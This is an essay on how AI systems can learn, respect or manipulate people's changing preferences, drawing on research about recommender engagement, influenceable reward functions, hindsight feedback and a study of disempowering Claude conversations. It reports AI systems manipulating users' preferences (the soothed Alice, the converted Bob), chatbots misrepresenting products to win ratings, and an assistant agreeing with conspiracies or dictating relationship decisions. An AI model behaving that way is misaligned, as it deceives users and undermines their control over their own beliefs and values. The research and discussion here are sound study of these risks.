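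Later researchers have accepted the need for assumptions and looked for weaker ones. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to have a program learn a person's planner rather than specify it in advance. The program still had to start from the assumption that the person was close to noisily rational, or be given the rewards for some tasks. Companies that train chatbots now often ask people which of two answers they prefer. This collects a judgement directly, but the usual formula for turning the comparisons into a reward function still treats people's inconsistencies as random slips.

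### Time spent and time valued

Platforms that rank posts or videos face cases like Nadia's millions of times a day. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg et al., 2022) models a platform that is meant to make its users happy but can measure only how much they use it. The users have inconsistent preferences, so they may spend a long time on the platform and get little out of it.

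A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose Nadia decides calmly whether to open the app, but once she is watching, she decides on impulse whether to continue. The first video is worth 10 to her. Each later one leaves her 0.5 worse off than going to bed.

| Chance that she continues after each video | Average number of videos | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 10 − (4 × 0.5) = 8 |
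| 95% | 20 | 10 − (19 × 0.5) = 0.5 |
| 96% | 25 | 10 − (24 × 0.5) = −2 |

As the company makes the app harder to put down, Nadia watches more and enjoys it less. At 96% she would be better off never opening it, so she deletes it. The company sees her use climb steadily and then fall to zero, which is one of the patterns Kleinberg and colleagues try to explain. But if the later videos were each worth 0.5 *more* to her than going to bed, a visit of 20 videos would be worth 19.5, and longer visits would be good for her. The company can't tell from the number of videos she watches whether its change has helped or hurt her. This result is theoretical, so we can't use it to estimate how many real users are in Nadia's position.

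Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) estimated this with a randomised experiment in *Digital Addiction*. According to a later policy brief by Allcott and colleagues, the experiment studied roughly 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 64 in 2020 and tested two interventions. One temporarily paid people to use social media less, and the other let them set limits on their own future screen time.

People who could set limits used social media substantially less, which suggests that they had been spending more time on it than they wanted. The payments continued to affect use after they stopped, so social media use seems to be partly a habit. Allcott and colleagues used these results and a model of habits and self-control to estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

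For Nadia's two hours, 31% would be about 37 minutes, leaving 83 that she presumably wanted, whereas her limit implies that she wanted only 30. The figure is an average across many people, so it can't show that her limit was too strict, but it is a reason not to assume that all use beyond a limit is a mistake. It also depends on the model's assumption that people's plans are a better guide to what they want than their later behaviour. Someone who thought most users were like Omar could accept the data and reject that assumption.

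People may look longest at things they would rather not see. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli and colleagues compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm chose for people with those they would have seen in chronological order, and asked them about both. The algorithm showed them more emotional and hostile political content, and they did not prefer the political tweets it chose. Clicks and replies were therefore a poor guide to which political tweets people wanted. Ranking tweets by what people said they wanted reduced the hostility but possibly strengthened echo chambers. Asking people what they want therefore doesn't remove every concern, since they may sincerely like reading their own side.

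### What other evidence can add

Nadia's stated plan is the easiest evidence to collect. If she says at breakfast that she wants to be asleep by eleven, the observer learns what the limit is for, and can suggest starting the videos earlier if she wants sleep rather than less video. But people also state plans because they want others to think they have them. Nadia might also say 30 minutes because she expects to watch for twice as long as she says, and an app that locked her out after 30 minutes would then be stricter than she intended.

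A limit is better evidence than a remark if she has to give something up to keep it. If she can dismiss it with one tap, setting it may express little more than a wish. If she chooses a version that locks the app until morning, and renews it after living with it for a month, she has shown that she will give up some late nights to keep it. Even so, someone like Omar might renew it every morning for the same mistaken reason. The absence of a limit doesn't show that a user is content, because Allcott and colleagues found evidence that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems and give too little attention to how habits form.

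When people report on an evening afterwards, they know what it was like, which they didn't when they made a plan or set a limit. Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is real* notes that in the Allcott experiment, both interventions narrowed the gap between people's actual screen time and the amount they called ideal. Participants also said they were less likely to lose sleep over their phones, or to use them to procrastinate or escape anxiety. The results are encouraging, but participants knew they were in a study of screen time and may have felt they ought to report an improvement. The timing of the question can also affect the answer. If the app asks Nadia at seven in the morning whether last night was worth it, she will be tired and may have forgotten how much she laughed.

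A researcher could tell Nadia's case from Omar's by locking the app after 30 minutes on randomly chosen nights, with their agreement, and asking them at midday how they feel. If Omar is hardly more tired after a long evening, he has been exaggerating at breakfast how much long evenings tire him, and he could try a longer limit. If Nadia can barely work after one, she has been underestimating at night how tired she will be. Once they have seen their results, the researcher should let Nadia and Omar decide how much tiredness a good evening is worth, since the experiment can't measure that.

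## Acting for someone whose preferences you can change

The company behind Nadia's video app can please her by finding videos that suit her or by getting her to want the videos it already has. If it measures only her satisfaction, it can't tell which it has done. Parents and teachers also shape wishes that they later have to respect, but they usually know they are doing it. A program that tries millions of small variations and keeps whatever scores best can change what Nadia wants without anyone planning it.

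Most methods of training AI systems treat people's preferences as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food.

So far, the assistant is in much the same position as Odysseus's crew. But suppose its developers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and soothing people's worries about their health satisfies them more than encouraging them to eat well. The assistant soothes Alice, and she stops worrying and is happy with her burgers. The Alice who made the first request would be horrified. Her new wish is sincere, but it is poor evidence that the assistant is serving her well, because the assistant helped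 to produce it.

### A reward function that can change

Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function of ordinary reinforcement learning with a family of them, one for each "cognitive state" the person might be in. The program's actions can change the world, as usual, but they can also change the person's cognitive state. This set-up is called a dynamic reward Markov decision process.

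A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person rates an outcome, so moods and beliefs count as well as values. Carroll and colleagues define it this broadly because current methods of learning what people want can't reliably separate them. If one course of action is best according to every state the person could reach, the program should take it. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which state's ratings count.

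Their simplest example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can show him some or leave him alone. If it shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. If it then leaves him alone for a step, he goes back to disliking them. Each version of Bob has a view about what the system should do both when he is a conspiracy theorist and when he isn't.

| | System shows conspiracy content | System leaves him alone |
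|---|---|---|
| Original Bob's score | −100 | 10 |
| Conspiracy theorist Bob's score | 100 | −100 |

One natural idea is to score each moment by the preference Bob has at that moment, since he is the one living through it. Over two steps, leaving him alone scores 10 + 10 = 20, while showing him conspiracy content scores −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, leaving him alone scores 30 and showing him the content scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Any system that maximises this score over more than two steps will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues think recommendation systems come close to scoring this way when developers use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time, because each click reflects what the user wants when they click.

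The result doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. Even if original Bob hated the first exposure ten times as much, at −1,000, the system would still convert him when planning at least thirteen steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for permanent changes. A system that plans far enough ahead will make such a change if the person's average score afterward would be higher than the best average they could have without it.

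The argument that converting Bob is right if he would be so much happier relies on adding up the scores, which assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs. That assumption is as doubtful here as it was for Rosa before and after she became a parent. We also can't let the original Bob lower his score until the total no longer favors conversion, because the other Bob could raise his in reply, and so on without end.

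Making the system short-sighted prevents some harmful influence but encourages other kinds. A system that looks only one step ahead would leave original Bob alone, because the first exposure scores so badly. It would also never learn the many kinds of influence that take several steps. But short-sightedness encourages clickbait, which attracts clicks immediately and only later makes users stop trusting the system's recommendations. YouTube tried planning further ahead partly to avoid clickbait.

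### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that developers could give such a system. In the table, Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories except where noted.

| Objective | What it optimises | What happens to Bob | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each moment, scored by his preference at that moment | The system converts him if it plans more than two steps ahead | It pays to make people easier to please |
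| Final reward | Every moment, scored by the preference he ends up with | The system converts him, even with only one step | Any influence is fine if he approves at the end |
| Initial reward | Every moment, scored by the preference he starts with | The system leaves him alone, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist it keeps him one | He can't change his mind, and may be miserable later |
| Natural shifts reward | Each moment, scored by the preferences he would have had without the system | The system leaves him alone | It gives no credit for helping him become wiser than he would have been, and can still allow bad influence |
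| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but only if his preferences develop as they would have without the system | The system leaves him alone | It may rule out nearly everything useful |
| Myopic reward | Only the current step, scored by his current preference | The system leaves him alone, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist it keeps him one | Later costs don't count, so clickbait looks good |
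| Privileged reward | Every moment, scored by one preference that the designer considers correct | It depends which Bob the designer picks | Someone has to pick |
| ParetoUD | A plan that no reachable Bob rates below inaction, and that can't be improved for one Bob without costing another | The system leaves him alone | Inaction may be the only plan that passes |

Under initial reward, the system gains nothing by making Bob easier to please, but it would push Parfit's poet to write poems long after he had come to hate writing them. It could also harm someone whose initial wishes were unhealthy. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose developers learn what a user called Charlie wants and then train it to satisfy those wants as fully as possible. If Charlie starts out attached to unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would have come to question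 them without it.

Carroll and colleagues compare the usual training of chatbots to final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it. A chatbot can then score well by flattering them or hiding its mistakes. Privileged reward avoids this if the designer chooses well which preferences to use, and extrapolated volition is one attempt to define a good choice.

Five of the eight objectives leave original Bob alone, and a sixth does if the designer picks original Bob's preference. Choosing whichever of these seems least restrictive also affects what happens in another of Carroll and colleagues' examples. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her there. Tired Diana doesn't want a nudge. Once she has exercised, she has more energy and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. Her scores are the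 same as Bob's, so the five objectives that leave original Bob alone also leave her on the couch.

Many people would leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. If they are right, no objective that uses only the scores and the effects of each action can give the right answer in both cases, because the two cases have the same scores and effects. A designer could add more information, such as what Bob would want if his beliefs were accurate. Conspiracy theories are usually false, so this is a good reason to discount what Bob wants after he is converted, but it doesn't help with Diana, who may know all about exercise in both states and still judge the nudges differently in each.

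### Why inaction may be all that is left

ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguously desirable") is the most cautious proposal in the table. It lets a system influence a person only if every version of that person the system could bring about would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. If two plans pass and one is better for some version of the person and worse for none, the system should choose that one.

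Over three steps, original Bob rates being left alone at 30. He rates being shown conspiracy content even once at 10 + 10 − 100 = −80, so he vetoes it. Converted Bob rates being left alone at −300 and would welcome any exposure, but his support makes no difference because every version of Bob has to agree.

The rule can also block things that original Bob would like. Suppose the system can offer him a short lesson in checking sources. Original Bob scores the lesson at 20 and being left alone at 10. The conspiracy theorist scores them at −150 and −100, so the system isn't allowed to offer the lesson. This second Bob doesn't exist and never will unless the system creates him, but he has a veto because it could. If the system's developers removed its ability to show conspiracy content, it couldn't create him and would be allowed to offer the lesson.

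Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very conservative. They suggest that if it permits only inaction, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. That is reasonable for a new product that may turn people into conspiracy theorists. It is less helpful for Alice, because an assistant that does nothing when she asks for a burger acts on her earlier preference over her current one. Inaction isn't even possible for a news feed, which has to show its users something.

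They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help friends and children in acceptable ways without a theory of which preferences to act on. But friends usually know things missing from Bob's table of scores, including how the other person came to change.

### Judging how the change came about

In *The Value Change Problem*, a series of online posts, the researcher Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. For Ammann, whether a change is legitimate depends on how it happens, not on whether the new values are better. Ammann's provisional test is how far the person directs the change and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it.

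Three people in the series come to love jazz. Daniel is bored by it but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening carefully and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love jazz. Finley has no view about jazz until a recommendation system keeps playing videos about it, and within weeks is obsessed. Daniel's change seems legitimate, unlike Elsa's. Finley could have stopped watching at any point, but didn't set out to like jazz, and such systems can encourage compulsive use. Ammann thinks Finley's case has features of both legitimate and illegitimate change.

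This explains why Bob and Diana seem different despite having the same scores. If Diana installed the trainer because she wanted to become someone who exercises, she is directing the change, much as Daniel did, whereas Bob never asked for conspiracy theories. But most people who use recommendation systems are like Finley, so the test is least clear in the cases designers face most often.

It may also be too strict. Some good changes can't be stopped halfway, such as those Rosa would go through if she had a child. Ammann accepts that insisting on legitimacy would mean giving up some good outcomes, such as everyone in the world becoming peaceful at the press of a button, but thinks that abandoning it would risk much worse ones.

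The danger of *preventing* change gets less attention. A government that stopped people from taking up new pursuits would restrict their freedom, and Ammann argues that AI systems could have a similar effect by accident. Ammann draws on Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which people replace a rich value with a simple measure and gradually stop noticing what the measure leaves out. Someone who reads job applications may realise halfway through that the company needs a different kind of person from the one it advertised for, but a program that scores every application against the advert never will. Similarly, if an assistant suggests hobbies based only on what someone already likes, that person is less likely to find anything really new.

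Alice's assistant could do this too. If it judges every meal by calories, it may steer her away from the long dinners where she would have discovered that she cares more about her friends than about her weight. Ammann gives reasons to expect such effects but doesn't measure them, so we don't know how common they are.

### Feedback after the outcome

A more practical proposal is to change when people give feedback. Someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the adviser can raise the rating by making them too hopeful. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this incentive in *RLHS* by training with simulated hindsight.

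In one study, researchers trained chatbots to advise shoppers. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the shopper had to ask about them. In one example, a shopper needed a screen with 8K resolution, and none of the three had it. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did. In the alternative method, a second AI model simulated what the shopper would decide and what would happen next. The evaluator, also an AI model standing in for a person, saw this simulated outcome before rating the chatbot. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect, because the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by describing the product more attractively.

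Liang and colleagues then tested the chatbots on 200 people online. Participants rated the chatbot right after the conversation. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers used returns to measure regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
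|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a company that collected only those would not have known that one of its chatbots was misleading people. This is good evidence against relying on immediate ratings, although the shop was artificial and each choice was simple.

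But the researchers gave each participant one requirement that stayed fixed throughout, and their definition of a user's interests also contains a single, fixed set of preferences. Hindsight shows whether the shopper got what they wanted, which is useless if the adviser has changed what they want. An evaluator who had to rate Bob's recommendations as Bob would after a month of conspiracy videos would give them an excellent rating. It is circular to justify changing people's preferences by citing the later approval that the change produced.

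### Putting limits on how preferences develop

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) favor governing an assistant's influence on people's preferences over trying to eliminate it, which they think is a mistake. They argue that preferences have several layers, from immediate cravings through practical goals and a sense of identity to abstract values. All of these change over time, and people form them partly by using tools and talking to others. Because any assistant will therefore have some effect on them, Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing.

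In their proposal, the system estimates what would improve a person's well-being and pursues it within certain limits. One limit is on inner conflict. At each step, the designer measures how far the person's layers disagree about what to do, adds up the disagreement over time, and rejects any plan whose total exceeds a fixed tolerance. For Alice, the disagreement is large when her craving makes her very likely to choose a burger and her health goal makes her very unlikely to. Another limit is on later regret, and it rules out a plan if the person would be too dissatisfied with it when looking back at the end.

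The assistant that soothed Alice's worries could pass both tests. Once she no longer cares about her health, her layers agree about the burger, and she is content when she looks back. Converted Bob could pass them too, if he wants conspiracy theories at every level and is glad to have found them. Kanwal and Tran also want people's values to stay grounded in good evidence and protected from manipulation, and ruling out such cases would depend mostly on these requirements. But to apply them, a designer needs to know what influence counts as manipulation, and that was unclear in Finley's case.

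Kanwal and Tran call their proposal a sketch. Someone would still have to choose the tolerances and infer each layer from what a person says and does, which we can't do reliably even for Nadia and her videos. But their distinction between what a system chooses to do and how its designers present the choices is already useful. If Alice's assistant puts burgers at the top of the menu, a person may have made that decision, and a person can change it without retraining anything.

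### What happens with real assistants

The example of Alice and Bob is invented, so it can't show how often assistants influence people in ways they might object to. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

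"Who's in Charge? Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage" counts someone as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone deeply values, so the paper mainly rates the potential for disempowerment. For example, if a woman asks whether her boyfriend is a bad person and Claude declares him "toxic" and tells her to leave, that potential exists whether or not she would have reached the same view herself.

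Identifying the cases took four steps.

1. A small AI model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones.
2. A larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each of the three kinds of distortion.
3. If the potential was moderate or severe, the larger model also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as the user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.
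4. The software grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so that the researchers could study patterns without reading private messages.

In a check against human ratings, over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human's. That is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, because "moderate" counts as agreeing with "severe". Both models were also versions of Claude.

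| What could be distorted | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, but for an assistant that has 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 cases daily. The risk was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

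Users usually invited the influence by asking who was in the right or what to text someone they were dating, and they often used the answer word for word. Some sent a message that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others came to believe in elaborate conspiracies after Claude agreed with them, and ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most of them still held these beliefs when the conversation ended, so they expressed no regret.

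To find out whether users liked such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 other conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, in which users had given Claude a thumbs up or a thumbs down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs up more often than average.

Nobody went back weeks later to ask these users what they thought. The nearest evidence comes from conversations with signs that harm had already happened. Where the harm was to actions or value judgments, ratings were well below average, partly because the researchers counted regret as a sign of harm, and people who regret taking advice tend to rate it badly. Where users had adopted false beliefs, ratings were above average. A company that trains its assistant on such ratings would learn about mistakes that users notice, but it might also reward the assistant for mistakes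 that go unnoticed.

Many companies train on a separate model that predicts which answers people will prefer, rather than directly on users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They invented 360 situations that invited disempowering answers, had Claude write 32 answers to each, and used the model to choose among them. This barely changed how common disempowering answers were, so the model didn't reproduce users' apparent preference for such answers, but it didn't filter them out either.

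The ratings also suggest that moderate and severe cases became more common during 2025, especially from around June. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know why. New versions of Claude came out about then, but users may also have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

The study can't show that Claude changed what anyone values, because it covers single conversations and doesn't compare similar people who got different answers. Someone who asks a chatbot to condemn her boyfriend may already have made up her mind. Experiments can provide better evidence. Kanwal and Tran cite one in which researchers had people stop using Facebook before the 2018 US election, which made them less politically polarised and raised their reported well-being. Researchers could similarly give some volunteers an assistant that delivers verdicts on relationships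 and others one that asks what they want from a partner, then interview both groups three months later.

### What to do about Alice

Alice now wants a burger, and her assistant has her earlier instruction to refuse. Its designer has at least four options.

The assistant could order the burger. Alice is a competent adult, her latest request would normally take priority, and one burger will do her little harm. But if the assistant always gives in, there was no point in asking it to refuse.

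The assistant could refuse to place the order, as Alice asked it to. She made the rule because she expected this request, and she probably knows her own cravings well. Refusing is also much easier to justify than locking up the monk who wants to leave, because Alice can still phone the restaurant herself. It is harder to justify if the assistant controls all her shopping, or if she has been asking calmly for months.

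The assistant could offer to order the burger in half an hour if she still wants it. A craving may pass in that time, but a real change of mind will last. However, she is hungry now, and if the assistant keeps extending the wait, it is in effect refusing to order.

The assistant could also try to talk her out of it. Reminding her why she made the rule, in her own words, gives her a reason she has already accepted. But an assistant that is free to search for whatever argument works on her could just as easily soothe her worries about her health. So the designer should limit it to one reminder, and shouldn't train it on whether she ends up satisfied or whether she gives in.

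The best time to choose between these is when Alice makes the rule. The assistant can ask how she wants to be able to cancel it, and suggest that a cancellation take effect the next morning. That would protect her from tonight's craving but leave her free to drop the rule from tomorrow. If she never answered the question, the assistant should probably remind her of the rule once and then order the food, because a burger she later regrets would do her little harm, while a refusal could hold her to a rule she may have outgrown. Refusing by default makes sense for a gambler who has asked the assistant to block transfers to a casino, because he could lose his savings before morning.

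The designer also has to consider why Alice cancelled. If her doctor has told her that she is well again, the assistant should drop the rule. If the assistant has spent weeks telling her not to worry, it should show her what it said and ask her again. She may not be able to tell how much those messages affected her, but the designer can find out how much they affect users in general. To do this, the designer can have the assistant say nothing about health to a randomly chosen group. If far fewer people in that group cancel their rules, the assistant has been changing its users' minds, and the designer shouldn't count their cancellations as a sign that it is serving them well.
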